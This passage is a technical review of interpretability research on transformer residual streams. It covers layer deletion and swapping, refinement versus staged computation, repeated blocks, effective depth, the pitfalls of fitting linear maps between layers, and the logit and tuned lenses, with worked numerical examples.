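Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. Interfering with the first layer, which Lad and colleagues take to be an extension of the embedding, was again catastrophic and spread the model's predictions thinly over many tokens. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which the researchers read as a sign that some of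 the operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

Short updates are enough to explain this difference. If neighbouring blocks have updates f and g, running f first gives approximately h + f + g + G′f, where G′ is the Jacobian of g, and running g first gives approximately h + f + g + F′g, where F′ is the Jacobian of f. Swapping the blocks therefore only replaces G′f with F′g, both products of two small quantities, while deleting a block removes a whole update. For example, suppose the state starts at 1, one block multiplies it by 1.1 and the other adds 0.1. Multiplying first gives 1.2 and adding first gives 1.21, but deleting either block gives 1.1. Any residual network with short, weakly interacting updates will tolerate swaps, whether or not its blocks refine a shared estimate.

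Averages over ordinary text can also hide specialised layers. If a layer is essential for only one token in a hundred, deleting it will barely change the overall perplexity. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that mathematical tasks were the one consistent exception to the robustness found in earlier deletion studies. In one of those studies, removing half of the models' layers had no significant effect on their performance on a broad test of knowledge, but made them much worse at mathematics.

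### Stages with different jobs

An alternative to the refinement view is that layers do distinct jobs in a fixed order. Lad and colleagues propose four stages. First, the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. Next it builds features from the context, and from about halfway it turns these features into candidates for the next token. In the last stage, it sharpens the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed. As evidence, they cite that early attention concentrates on the previous five tokens, and that neurons that raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens appear later. They call the scheme a hypothesis and warn that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

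The refinement view conflicts most directly with the four-stage account over the second stage, where Lad and colleagues see very little progress towards the prediction. They measured progress with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix directly to a middle layer's state. Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable. In two model families, its top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. When they trained a translator for each layer, a method called the tuned lens, the decoded predictions improved steadily with depth. The apparent lack of progress may therefore come partly from the logit lens, since a layer can hold information about the next token in a form that the final matrix doesn't decode.

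Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same steady improvement in Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that also use pre-norm residual blocks, so it isn't specific to attention. They say it is unclear whether refinement describes post-norm transformers, which normalise the stream itself after each addition. In Mamba, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, even the trained lens decodes the earliest states as the current token. The quantity being estimated therefore changes across layers, which weakens the idea of a single running estimate.

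Csordás and colleagues looked for the division of labour by intervening on Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten school-level maths problems. They skipped a layer and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed, taking the maximum over positions and prompts so that rarely used layers would show up. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens barely affected the tokens that followed, except for some layers near the top. Yet the second-half layers mattered as much as the others for the prediction at the current token.

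This is good evidence for refinement in the second half, where layers contribute to the same output and depend little on one another, as they would if each added its own correction. At about the same depth, the updates become shorter relative to the stream, logit-lens predictions begin to match the final prediction, and the average cosine between update and state turns from negative to positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret this change of sign as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them. The strengthening must be selective to affect the output, because the final normalisation cancels any equal scaling of all features.

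### A question that takes two steps

Completing the prompt "The capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands is" takes two lookups, from Machu Picchu to Peru and from Peru to Lima. We can reduce the state to two numbers that start at zero, p (the evidence for Peru) and c (the evidence for Lima). The loss is 1 − c. In a sequential network, block A adds 1 to p, and block B then adds p to c. In a refining network, each block adds 0.5 to c.

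| Test | Sequential network | Refining network |
|---|---|---|
| Final c | 1 | 1 |
| Final c after swapping the blocks | 0 | 1 |
| Final c after deleting block A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Update · gradient, with the loss read directly from the state | A: 0, B: −1 | A: −0.5, B: −0.5 |
| Update · gradient, with the gradient traced back from the final loss | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −0.5, B: −0.5 |

The last two rows differ because they use different gradients. The direct gradient comes from applying the classifier to the current state, and it gives block A no credit because evidence for Peru doesn't raise the probability of Lima. The backpropagated gradient runs through the remaining blocks, so it gives A credit for supplying what B needs. Almost any useful block gets a negative score with the backpropagated gradient, so that score can't distinguish the two networks. Belrose and colleagues' derivation uses the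 direct gradient, but software returns the backpropagated one by default. The Pythia result supports refinement much more strongly if they measured the direct gradient.

If each lookup must happen after the previous one, questions that need more lookups should rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of lookups, and on competition mathematics problems graded by difficulty. For each number of lookups and each difficulty level, they took 20 examples and computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the number of lookups or with difficulty.

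They also replaced individual tokens' states in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find how deep into the network the model still uses each token. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, with no delay for the later steps of the calculation. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but the second half of the network again had little effect.

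These results are evidence against a model that does one lookup after another for as long as the question requires. They are weaker evidence against any sequential lookup. Both lookups about Machu Picchu could happen in order within the first half of the layers, and a shift of a few layers would be hard to see in an average over 20 questions. The model might also have memorised a direct link from Machu Picchu to Lima, or fail on the longest questions, and in either case there would be no extra steps to find. Csordás and colleagues also map the direct effects between layers and find isolated pairs whose order matters, because one layer clearly builds on the other's output. They compare these pairs to induction heads, in which attention in one layer prepares information that attention in a later layer uses to continue a repeated pattern.

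Csordás and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing models of different depth. They trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. They found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, and they argue that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. These maps connect two separate networks, unlike the fitted linear maps between layers of one network. They measured the length of the error relative to the length of the state, so a new computation in a few low-variance directions would barely change the result.

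### Reusing the same block

If layers repeat one operation, we should be able to replace many of them with copies of a single block. Refinement does not require this, since different blocks can improve the same estimate in different ways. Successful replacement also would not show that the layers refine one estimate, because a block applied twice can do different work the second time if the state has changed.

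Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested whether a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can replace all the layers of a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They hypothesized that these blocks can reproduce the state at every layer of the original to within a small error, using no more computation than the original.

They divided the layers into contiguous phases with similar states and trained one full transformer block for each phase. For the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, the results were:

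| Network | Image classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| 3 repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 |
| 4 repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| Original | 84.5% | 47.5 |
| Smaller DINOv2 model | 80.9% | 44.6 |

Two blocks keep 96% of the classification accuracy, and three keep 98%. Performance drops more on segmentation, which requires labelling every part of the image. Even four blocks perform worse than the smaller DINOv2 model on this task, so the copies lose some local detail.

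Accuracy depended heavily on how the blocks were trained. When each block learned only to predict the next state from the true present one, the assembled three-block network reached 3.9% accuracy. Training the blocks on their own earlier predictions as well, while phasing out the true states, raised this to 72.7%. Good one-step prediction therefore did not guarantee a good rollout. Giving each block the layer number as an extra input added another 2.5 points. That input makes the system non-autonomous even within a phase, so the figures in the table don't come from a strictly repeated rule.

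A full transformer block is flexible enough to imitate several different layers, so finding a good shared block doesn't prove that the original layers all compute the same thing. In a more direct test, swapping the original layers within a phase preserved accuracy, while swapping them between phases made the model collapse. This supports the view that the model has a few distinct phases, each with interchangeable layers, which combines elements of both views. But Jacobs and colleagues also found that repeated blocks reconstructed the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones, so a low reconstruction error can come from the architecture alone. Randomly skipping layers during training (stochastic depth) made the layers more alike and improved the reconstruction.

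Jacobs and colleagues also ran a perturbation test, which claims about attractors need. They pushed a state slightly off its path and found that its direction bent back towards the original one. Some of this bending may happen without any layer responding to the push. Suppose a state has length 10 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 1, which turns it by 5.7 degrees. If later updates add 30 along the original direction, the angle shrinks to 1.4 degrees even though the added vector is unchanged. The states in these models do grow with depth, so separating growth from correction would require a comparison with updates recorded from the undisturbed run.

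Looped language models apply the same layers repeatedly, so they are autonomous from one full pass to the next, provided nothing in the model depends on the pass number. This could help with two-step questions, such as one that requires identifying Peru and then recalling its capital. An ordinary transformer can complete the second step only if it stores the link from Peru to Lima in a layer after the one that identifies Peru. A looped model can identify Peru on one pass and look up its capital on the next with the same weights.

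Some evidence suggests that looped models use their depth differently from standard ones. Csordás and colleagues compared MoEUT, a design with shared layers, with a standard transformer, each with 244 million parameters and trained on mathematics problems. In four examples, MoEUT used more of its layers to work out the answer, and the depth it used varied more with the problem. When the models were no longer trained to predict the question text, both used more of their depth. On problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy then rose from 36% to 63%, overtaking the standard model, which rose from 41% to 48%. Four examples are too few to say much about how the models use their depth.

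Jastrzębski and colleagues found that ResNets with naively shared blocks overfitted and that their states exploded in size, though simple existing techniques helped. Sharing weights should have been easier if the layers had all been doing the same thing.

### Counting distinguishable states

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, ask how many statistically distinguishable states a stack of layers passes through. For each passage of text they average the states of all tokens at a given layer. They then compare layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1 that ignores rotations and overall scale. Their formula combines the similarities at every distance between layers, and it simplifies to

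effective depth = 1 / (average similarity over all pairs of layers)

where the average includes each layer paired with itself. If all L layers are completely dissimilar, the effective depth is L, and if they are all identical, it is 1.

Gahtan and colleagues measured effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30 in models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers. They warn against concluding that these models use only one or two layers' worth of computation. The stream accumulates, so later states contain the earlier ones. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size that is uncorrelated with all the others. The similarity between layers l and m is then l/m for l ≤ m, so it is 1/3 between layers 1 and 3. Averaging over all pairs gives an effective depth of 2L/(L+1) for L layers, which is always below 2. A 32-layer network in which every layer did something entirely new would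 therefore have an effective depth of 1.94.

Fifteen of the 16 language models fell 20% to 44% below that reference. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once every token's state had the same length. Updates of unequal size would also make a model differ from the reference, but correcting for size didn't remove the gap. Correlations between the updates explained most of it. This agrees with Zhou and Bordelon's finding that training partly aligned GPT-2's updates at different depths.

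If layers kept pushing one estimate in the same direction, their updates would be correlated, but correlated updates can also occur without refinement or training. Networks with random weights have effective depths in the same low range. Llama 3.1 8B has an effective depth of about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights, while training lowered the effective depth of most of the Qwen3.5 models. CKA also ignores rotations, so a layer that rotated every state in the same way would not change the measure, even if the rotation mattered a great deal to later layers.

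## Linear maps fitted between one layer and the next

A fitted linear map can predict one layer's states from another's, whereas CKA only measures how alike they are. The map is a single matrix, the same for every token, that brings the states at one layer as close as possible to the states at the next. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported that such maps score about 0.99 out of 1 in all the decoders they tested (transformers that predict text from left to right). But the identity baseline, which assumes no change between layers, can score nearly as high, so a high score may reveal little about what the blocks compute.

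### Fitting and testing the map

To fit the map, we run the model on some text and record every token's state before and after a block. The states before the block become the rows of a matrix X and the states after it the rows of a matrix Y, so both have n rows, one per token, and d columns. We subtract each column's average, then look for the d × d matrix A that minimises ‖XA − Y‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives

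A = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

If X has almost no variance along some directions, the inverse of XᵀX becomes very large along them. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to XᵀX before inverting. The last step is to apply A to tokens left out of the fit and compute R² on them. It's safest to take these tokens from documents not used in the fit, since tokens from the same text share much of their context.

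Without testing on held-out tokens, the score can be meaningless. In a plane, some linear map plus a shift will take any triangle to any other, so three tokens with two coordinates each always fit perfectly. The same holds in d dimensions for up to d + 1 tokens, provided their states are in general position. If Y is pure noise unrelated to X, the average R² on the n fitted tokens is d/(n − 1) once n exceeds d. With 4,096 coordinates, that average is 0.82 for 5,000 tokens, 0.20 for 20,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. On held-out tokens, it would be zero or less.

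*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) has this problem. It measures linearity in two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, both built on Mistral-7B, whose states have 4,096 coordinates. The data are 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens from 16 science questions. The paper reports that the text tokens are almost perfectly linear across layers, but with fewer tokens than coordinates, a linear map can fit them exactly whatever the layers do. The one exception is the first step, where repeated words start from identical vectors and end at different ones. The image tokens outnumber the coordinates five to one, so their scores are informative, although noise alone would score 0.19. For these tokens, linearity declined slightly with depth in LLaVA-NeXT and stayed steadier in OmniFusion. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this difference, because the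 token counts were the same for both models, but 16 questions are a small sample.

Even a well-tested linear fit depends on the text as well as the layer. Suppose a one-dimensional layer outputs x³. If its inputs are only ever −1 and 1, the outputs equal the inputs and the best-fitting slope is 1, although the derivative at both points is 3. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the fitted slope and the average derivative are both 3. Stein's lemma guarantees this agreement for Gaussian inputs, but residual-stream states aren't Gaussian. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), the best linear predictor of a layer's output and the layer's average Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 on real states, compared with 0.98 on synthetic states with the same mean and covariance. A fitted map is therefore a poor guide to how a layer would respond to a small change in its input.

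### The linearity score

Razzhigaev and colleagues start from the centred matrices X and Y and divide each by its overall norm, which gives X̃ and Ỹ. Their score is

linearity = 1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

They present it as a generalisation of Procrustes similarity, which compares two sets of points after the best rotation. But because A can be any matrix, the score is R². Rescaling X has no effect, because A can undo it, and dividing Y by its norm divides the squared error by ‖Y‖². The score is therefore 1 − ‖XA − Y‖²/‖Y‖² for the best A. Since Y is centred, this is the fraction of variance explained for the whole next state, pooled over all coordinates.

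The linearity score was close to 1 for layers of GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other decoders. Overfitting may have contributed, since the paper gives no token count and mentions no held-out test. But Razzhigaev and colleagues point to a more important cause, the small norm of each block's output relative to the stream. When they subtracted each layer's states from the next layer's and scored the difference, linearity fell substantially.

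### From the state to the update

A short calculation shows how much of the score the residual addition accounts for. Let U = Y − X be the centred updates. For any matrix A,

Y − XA = U − X(A − I)

where I is the identity matrix. Using A to predict the next state therefore makes exactly the same error as using A − I to predict the update. The two scores differ only in whether we divide that error by ‖Y‖² or by ‖U‖², so

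1 − R²(Y) = (1 − R²(U)) · ‖U‖² / ‖Y‖²

The identity baseline, A = I, predicts no change between layers, so it explains none of the update and scores 1 − ‖U‖²/‖Y‖² on the state. If the updates have a fifth of the state's norm, the baseline scores 0.96. A fitted linear map that scores 0.99 then leaves 0.01 of the state's variance unexplained, out of the 0.04 that the update contributes, so it explains 75% of the update's variance. If the updates have a tenth of the state's norm, the baseline itself scores 0.99, so the same score is compatible with an update that has no linear part.

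| Norm of update ÷ norm of next state | Identity baseline | Linear share of the update if the score is 0.99 | Linear share if the score is 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 75% | 97.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 89% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 96% | 99.6% |

Rounding also matters, because a reported 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995. If updates are a fifth as long as the state, the map could account for anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5% of the update.

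The ratio of norms also varies with depth. In measurements from *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), the first few and the final layers contribute much more to the stream, relative to its size, than the layers between them. If the score were 0.99 at every layer, the update would therefore be more linear at the two ends of the network than in the middle, where the score is least informative. Using the formula on such a model requires the ratio for centred data, because a large constant offset in the stream makes the ordinary ratio too small.

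For some purposes, it makes no difference whether the map predicts the next state or the update, because the leftover vector is the same. *ReSAE* (2026), for example, fits a ridge map between selected layers, subtracts the prediction, and trains sparse autoencoders on what remains. These autoencoders break a vector into many rarely active features, and the aim is for each one to encode only what is new at its layer.

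### What moves the score

Razzhigaev and colleagues tracked the state's linearity score through pretraining, using models with public intermediate checkpoints. The score, averaged over layers, fell gradually in all of them. The blocks could be becoming less linear as they learn, but longer updates would also lower the score. If half of the update were linear throughout training, growth in the updates from 10% to 14% of the state's norm would be enough to lower the score from 0.995 to 0.99.

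Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the update's own score, R²(U), which rose in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. The increase was only 0.004 for GPT-2 on one small language-inference task, but 0.382 for OPT-1.3B on yes-or-no questions. The length of the update can't directly explain the increase, because R²(U) divides by the update's own variance. The data might explain it as much as the weights do, since fine-tuning text is narrower than pretraining text and a nonlinear function looks more linear over a narrower range of inputs.

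Their regularisation experiment gave an odd result. They pretrained small models of the Mistral design on simple stories and textbooks, and added a penalty on the angle between neighbouring layers' states:

penalty = λ · Σ (1 − cos(h(l), h(l+1)))

This pulls successive states together, which should raise the state's linearity score. However, the layers became less linear when measured without the residual part, and the models improved. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the model with 650 million parameters and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the one with 150 million. GPT-4's ratings of the stories rose from 5.39 to 6.08 for the larger model and from 4.86 to 5.44 for the smaller one.

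Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the models make up for the smaller differences between layers with more nonlinear processing. They may be right, but R²(U) can also fall when the nonlinear part of an update stays the same. Suppose the linear part has variance 3 and the nonlinear part has variance 1, so R²(U) is 0.75. If the penalty reduces the linear variance to 1, perhaps by removing a rotation that later layers don't need, R²(U) falls to 0.5. Measuring the unexplained variance without normalizing it would distinguish the two explanations.

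I'm also cautious about the improvement because a third of the SuperGLUE gain at 650 million parameters comes from one yes-or-no task, on which the unregularised model scored 48.5%, about the same as guessing.

 The tables also give no spread over repeated training runs.

### Scoring the update directly

Mussabayev and Mussabayev define a score "excluding the residuals" that measures how well a linear map of X̃ reproduces the update, Ỹ − X̃. As printed, the formula gives the same number as the ordinary score, because the free matrix can absorb the subtracted X̃. Scoring the update requires dividing by the update's own norm. The published code for *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* describes its version as the linearity between X and Y − X, which would do this. Mussabayev and Mussabayev built on that code, so their plots may use the correct norm even though their printed formula does not.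 The choice makes no difference for their text tokens, because a fit with fewer tokens than coordinates is exact for the update too.

The same code calls this version of the score "centered", although both versions subtract the mean. The code's usage example applies them to two unrelated sets of 1,000 random vectors with 10 coordinates. The ordinary score should be about 0.01, as expected for unrelated data, but the update score should be about 0.5. When Y is unrelated to X, −X accounts for half the variance of the update Y − X, and that half is perfectly linear in X. A block that erases part of the stream therefore gets a high update score from the erasing alone. A sensible baseline is to predict the update with the best single multiple of the present state, which also scores 0.5 on the random vectors.

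Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the design of GPT-2 small and fitted a ridge map from each layer's states to the next. On held-out positions, the update implied by the map accounted for 74% of the real update in the median layer, and for 79% in a variant with a different activation function. Restricting the map to a rotation lowered the 74% to 63%.

These percentages are shares of length, so we have to square them to compare them with R². If an update is (3, 4) and the map correctly predicts only its first coordinate, the prediction covers 60% of the length but 36% of the squared length. Squaring 74% and 79% gives 55% and 62%. These are upper limits, because Oskin scores only the direction of each prediction, which amounts to assuming the best possible length. He also left the data uncentred, so a constant vector that a layer adds to every token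 can raise the score. His summary that a fixed linear map accounts for three quarters of what a layer adds is therefore too high if measured by R², which would put the share at somewhat over half at most. That is still a large linear part, and far more than the 0% that is possible with a state score of 0.99.

### Other states and other scores

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, fitted maps to states that they took "after layer normalization but before residual connections". They used 2,000 passages from Wikipedia, each at least 100 tokens long, which is ample for GPT-2's 768 coordinates. For each layer they report a residual norm, the length of the error divided by the length of the true output. The printed values run from 8.92 to 38.40. A least-squares fit on centred data can't have an error longer than the output itself, so these numbers make sense only as percentages. Squaring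 them gives the unexplained variance:

| GPT-2 layer | Residual norm | Implied R² | Effective rank reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.89% | 0.988 | 683 |
| 1 | 8.92% | 0.992 | 740 |
| 3 | 15.33% | 0.976 | 323 |
| 6 | 18.52% | 0.966 | 419 |
| 9 | 25.36% | 0.936 | 628 |
| 11 | 38.40% | 0.853 | 756 |

The linearity score here is below 0.99 in most layers and clearly lower in the last, but it stays above 0.9 in 11 of the 12. That is surprisingly high for states without the residual part, but the description of those states is ambiguous. They could be the blocks' outputs before the addition, in which case the map would predict one block's output from the previous block's output alone, without the rest of the stream that the block also reads. Or they could be the normalised copies of the stream that the blocks take as input, in which case the identity baseline would be high again because successive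 copies share most of their content. Under either reading, these figures are not R² for the update, so they aren't comparable with Oskin's 55%.

A different approach measures the nonlinearity of the activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside each block, rather than that of the stream. In *From Alexnet to Transformers*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023) did this for a decade of image-recognition networks and found that vision transformers were the most nonlinear of all the landmark designs. This is compatible with a near-linear residual stream, because a block can contain a strongly nonlinear function but add only a small vector to the stream, so the function barely affects how linear the state-to-state map is. They also found that residual connections make the activation functions themselves behave more linearly.

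They argue against R² as a measure of nonlinearity, partly because it has no lower limit and partly because it compares a fit only with the prediction of a constant. Their alternative, the affinity score, finds the affine map that best turns the cloud of inputs into the cloud of outputs, then measures the remaining mismatch between the clouds. The score doesn't depend on which input went to which output. Suppose a function takes the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 3, 2 and 4. The two clouds are identical, so the affinity score is a perfect 1, while R² is 0.64. This rarely matters for activation functions, most of which never reverse the order of their inputs. But a model of a trajectory has to predict where each token goes, so R² is the better measure there.

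### Outliers

A pooled R² weights each coordinate by its variance, so massive activations can dominate the score. Suppose a state has 100 coordinates, and 99 of them have a variance of 1, half of which the map explains. The last is a massive activation with a variance of 10,000, which the block passes on unchanged and the map predicts exactly. The pooled R² is then 1 − 49.5/10,099 ≈ 0.995, despite the poor fit in the other 99 coordinates.

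A single token with a huge state, usually the first of a text, inflates the score in the same way, as in the earlier example with a token at (1000, 0). The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token and refit, but this doesn't help with a coordinate that is large for every token. For that, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports the median of each coordinate's R² alongside the pooled score. In the example with 100 coordinates, the median would be 0.5. But the median counts a coordinate with hardly any variance as much as one that later layers rely on. And if the coordinates belong to the next state, each one's R² still benefits from the identity baseline.

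Scoring the update removes any outlier that the block leaves unchanged, since the outlier cancels in the subtraction. This fails in the layers where massive activations first appear, because the update itself adds the outlier there. It therefore makes sense to drop the first token, predict the update, and report the median over coordinates alongside the pooled value.

An average score of 0.99 can also hide rare tokens that the map predicts badly. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of tokens with much larger errors than the rest. They suggest that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing that matters for the model's behaviour.

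A follow-up, *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), compared each token's linear error with the amount of context its states carry. To measure context, they trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's states. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns. Tokens that carried more context also tended to have smaller linear errors, though the correlation ranged from only 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B. The errors are unnormalized distances, so a comma whose state hardly changes from layer to layer will have a small error even if none of its update is linear. Dividing each error by the length of the token's update would show whether the correlation remains.

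### The rank of a fitted map

The distinction between state and update matters even more for rank. If a block does nothing, the map for the next state is the identity, which has full rank, and the map for the update is zero. With 100 coordinates of equal variance, the best rank-10 map would then explain only 10% of the next state's variance, although the block changed nothing. Adding the identity to a low-rank map for the update generally gives a full-rank map for the state. A claim that layers are "low-rank" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether it describes the map for the state or the map for the update.

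Fu and colleagues report effective ranks for GPT-2 that fall from around 700 in the first layers to 323 and then climb back to 756, which they interpret as compression followed by expansion. However, their effective rank counts every singular value above a hundred-thousandth of the largest, and a direction that weak contributes almost nothing to the prediction. The count also depends heavily on the threshold. For layer 3, it is 64 with a threshold of a tenth of the largest value and 507 with a hundred-millionth. The counts for the early layers barely change with the threshold, so the dip in the middle is real in some sense, but its depth depends largely on how effective rank is defined.

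Measuring how well a map of limited rank predicts is more informative. Reduced-rank regression finds the best map of each rank k and shows how the score rises with k. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* defines effective rank as the smallest k that reaches 90% of the full map's R², and rejects the singular values of the fitted matrix as uninformative because outliers dominate them. Outliers can distort this effective rank too, since a single huge coordinate may supply 90% of the R². *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) avoids this by first whitening the later states, or rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. It then compares a rank-limited map's score with the best score that any linear predictor of the same rank could reach. However, whitening gives directions that contain little but noise as much weight as the rest.

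Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fits a separate linear map for each token, using only other tokens with similar states, and then applies the map to that token. Because the matrix varies from token to token, the combined prediction is nonlinear, and its accuracy doesn't measure how well a single matrix would do. Across DistilGPT2, several Pythia models and two Mamba models, Yoo reports average errors of 0.41 times the next state's length for the local linear maps and 0.43 times for small neural networks.

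Those errors look large beside a score of 0.99. Predicting no change gives a relative error equal to the update's length divided by the next state's length, so a map with an error of 0.41 does better only where the update is longer than 41% of the next state's length. The choice of map may partly explain the errors. For his main comparison across models, Yoo uses maps of rank 64 to predict the full next state, in models whose states have at least 512 coordinates. A map of that rank can't copy its input, because it has to rebuild the whole state from 64 directions. If the rank limit applied only to the update, the residual stream would do the copying and the map could use all 64 directions to predict what the block adds.

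## Translators from a middle layer to the output

A fitted map can reproduce nearly all of a state's variance and still lose information the prediction depends on, because the final matrix may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. A lens avoids this problem by turning a middle layer's state directly into a probability for every possible next token. Applying the lens at each layer gives the token's prediction trajectory.

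The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the first of these tools, the logit lens, in 2020. Seen from layer l, the model's output is

softmax( W · norm( h(l) + f_l(h(l)) + … + f_{L−1}(h(L−1)) ) )

where W is the final matrix and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero:

softmax( W · norm( h(l) ) )

The logit lens treats a middle layer's state as if it were the final state, as the identity baseline does, but we judge it by the tokens it predicts. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these predictions approached the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer.

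The logit lens fails in several other models. Belrose and colleagues tried it on a passage of text with GPT-Neo 2.7B and got no sensible predictions before layer 21, even though they used an extended version that keeps the model's real last block. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often returned the input token, the behavior described earlier. Models that use the same matrix to embed and decode tokens are prone to this, because a state that has changed little still resembles the input token's embedding.

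The logit lens also favours some words systematically. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities over a large amount of text, once for the lens and once for the model, and compared the two averages. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens drawn from p with a code designed for q. In GPT-Neo 2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure. Belrose and colleagues argue that such a biased trajectory can't represent a belief that changes with new evidence, because a rational belief never moves in a direction one could have predicted.

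### The tuned lens

Two assumptions of the logit lens are doubtful. The remaining updates may have a large average, which makes zero a poor substitute for them. And the same feature may lie along different directions at different layers, partly because a few coordinates with very high variance appear at some layers and not at others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned translator, a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer:

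softmax( W · norm( A_l h(l) + b_l ) )

Training starts with A_l as the identity and b_l as zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's output, while the model's own weights, including W, stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight GPUs. They also tried learning a new final matrix for each layer, which took longer and often gave worse perplexity.

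The translator is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token. If the model gives Lima 70% and Cusco 30%, the translator's loss is lowest when it gives the same 70% and 30%, even when the text continues with Cusco. Training therefore doesn't reward the translator for learning facts about the text that the model misses.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much lower bias in GPT-Neo. Translators also worked on layers near the one they were trained for. In Pythia 12B, moving a translator to another layer degraded its predictions less when the two layers had more similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78). Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, increasing KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. The format of the states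 therefore changes gradually with depth and persists after fine-tuning.

Part of the improvement in perplexity can come from b_l alone. If an early state contained nothing useful about the next token, the best prediction would be the model's average output, which mostly reflects how common each word is. A constant vector can supply roughly that prediction, which would lower both perplexity and bias without using the state. A lens that learns only b_l is therefore a better baseline for early layers than the logit lens.

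### Matching the output or matching the state

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, also go from a middle layer to the end in one linear step, but they fit their map to predict the final state, using least squares with no constant term. For a 48-layer GPT-2 with 1,600 coordinates, they trained on one random token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested on 3,000 other sentences. The map had a higher R² than the identity baseline across the network. When they decoded its predictions with the final matrix, the top token matched the model's in 28% to 45% of cases in the early layers. Up to layer 44, the map beat the logit lens by more than 20 percentage points.

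They also replaced individual parts of the blocks with fitted maps. Replacing attention reduced accuracy the least, even though attention is the only part that uses other tokens. Much of attention's output may have little effect on the top prediction for a typical token. The result doesn't show that attention is nearly linear in the token's own state, since Dhor and Chen found that this state predicts little of attention's output.

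A translator can decode well and still predict the final state badly. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no", and no final normalisation. Its middle state is (u, v), where u and v are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The remaining layers turn this state into (2u, 20v). The final matrix ignores the second coordinate and uses the first as the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", so the model always gives one of the words a probability of about 88%.

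| Map | Predicted final state | R² for the state | KL from the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator trained from the identity | (2u, v) | 0.11 | 0 bits |
| Best rank-one map for the state | (0, 20v) | 0.99 | 0.47 bits |
| Full least-squares map | (2u, 20v) | 1 | 0 bits |

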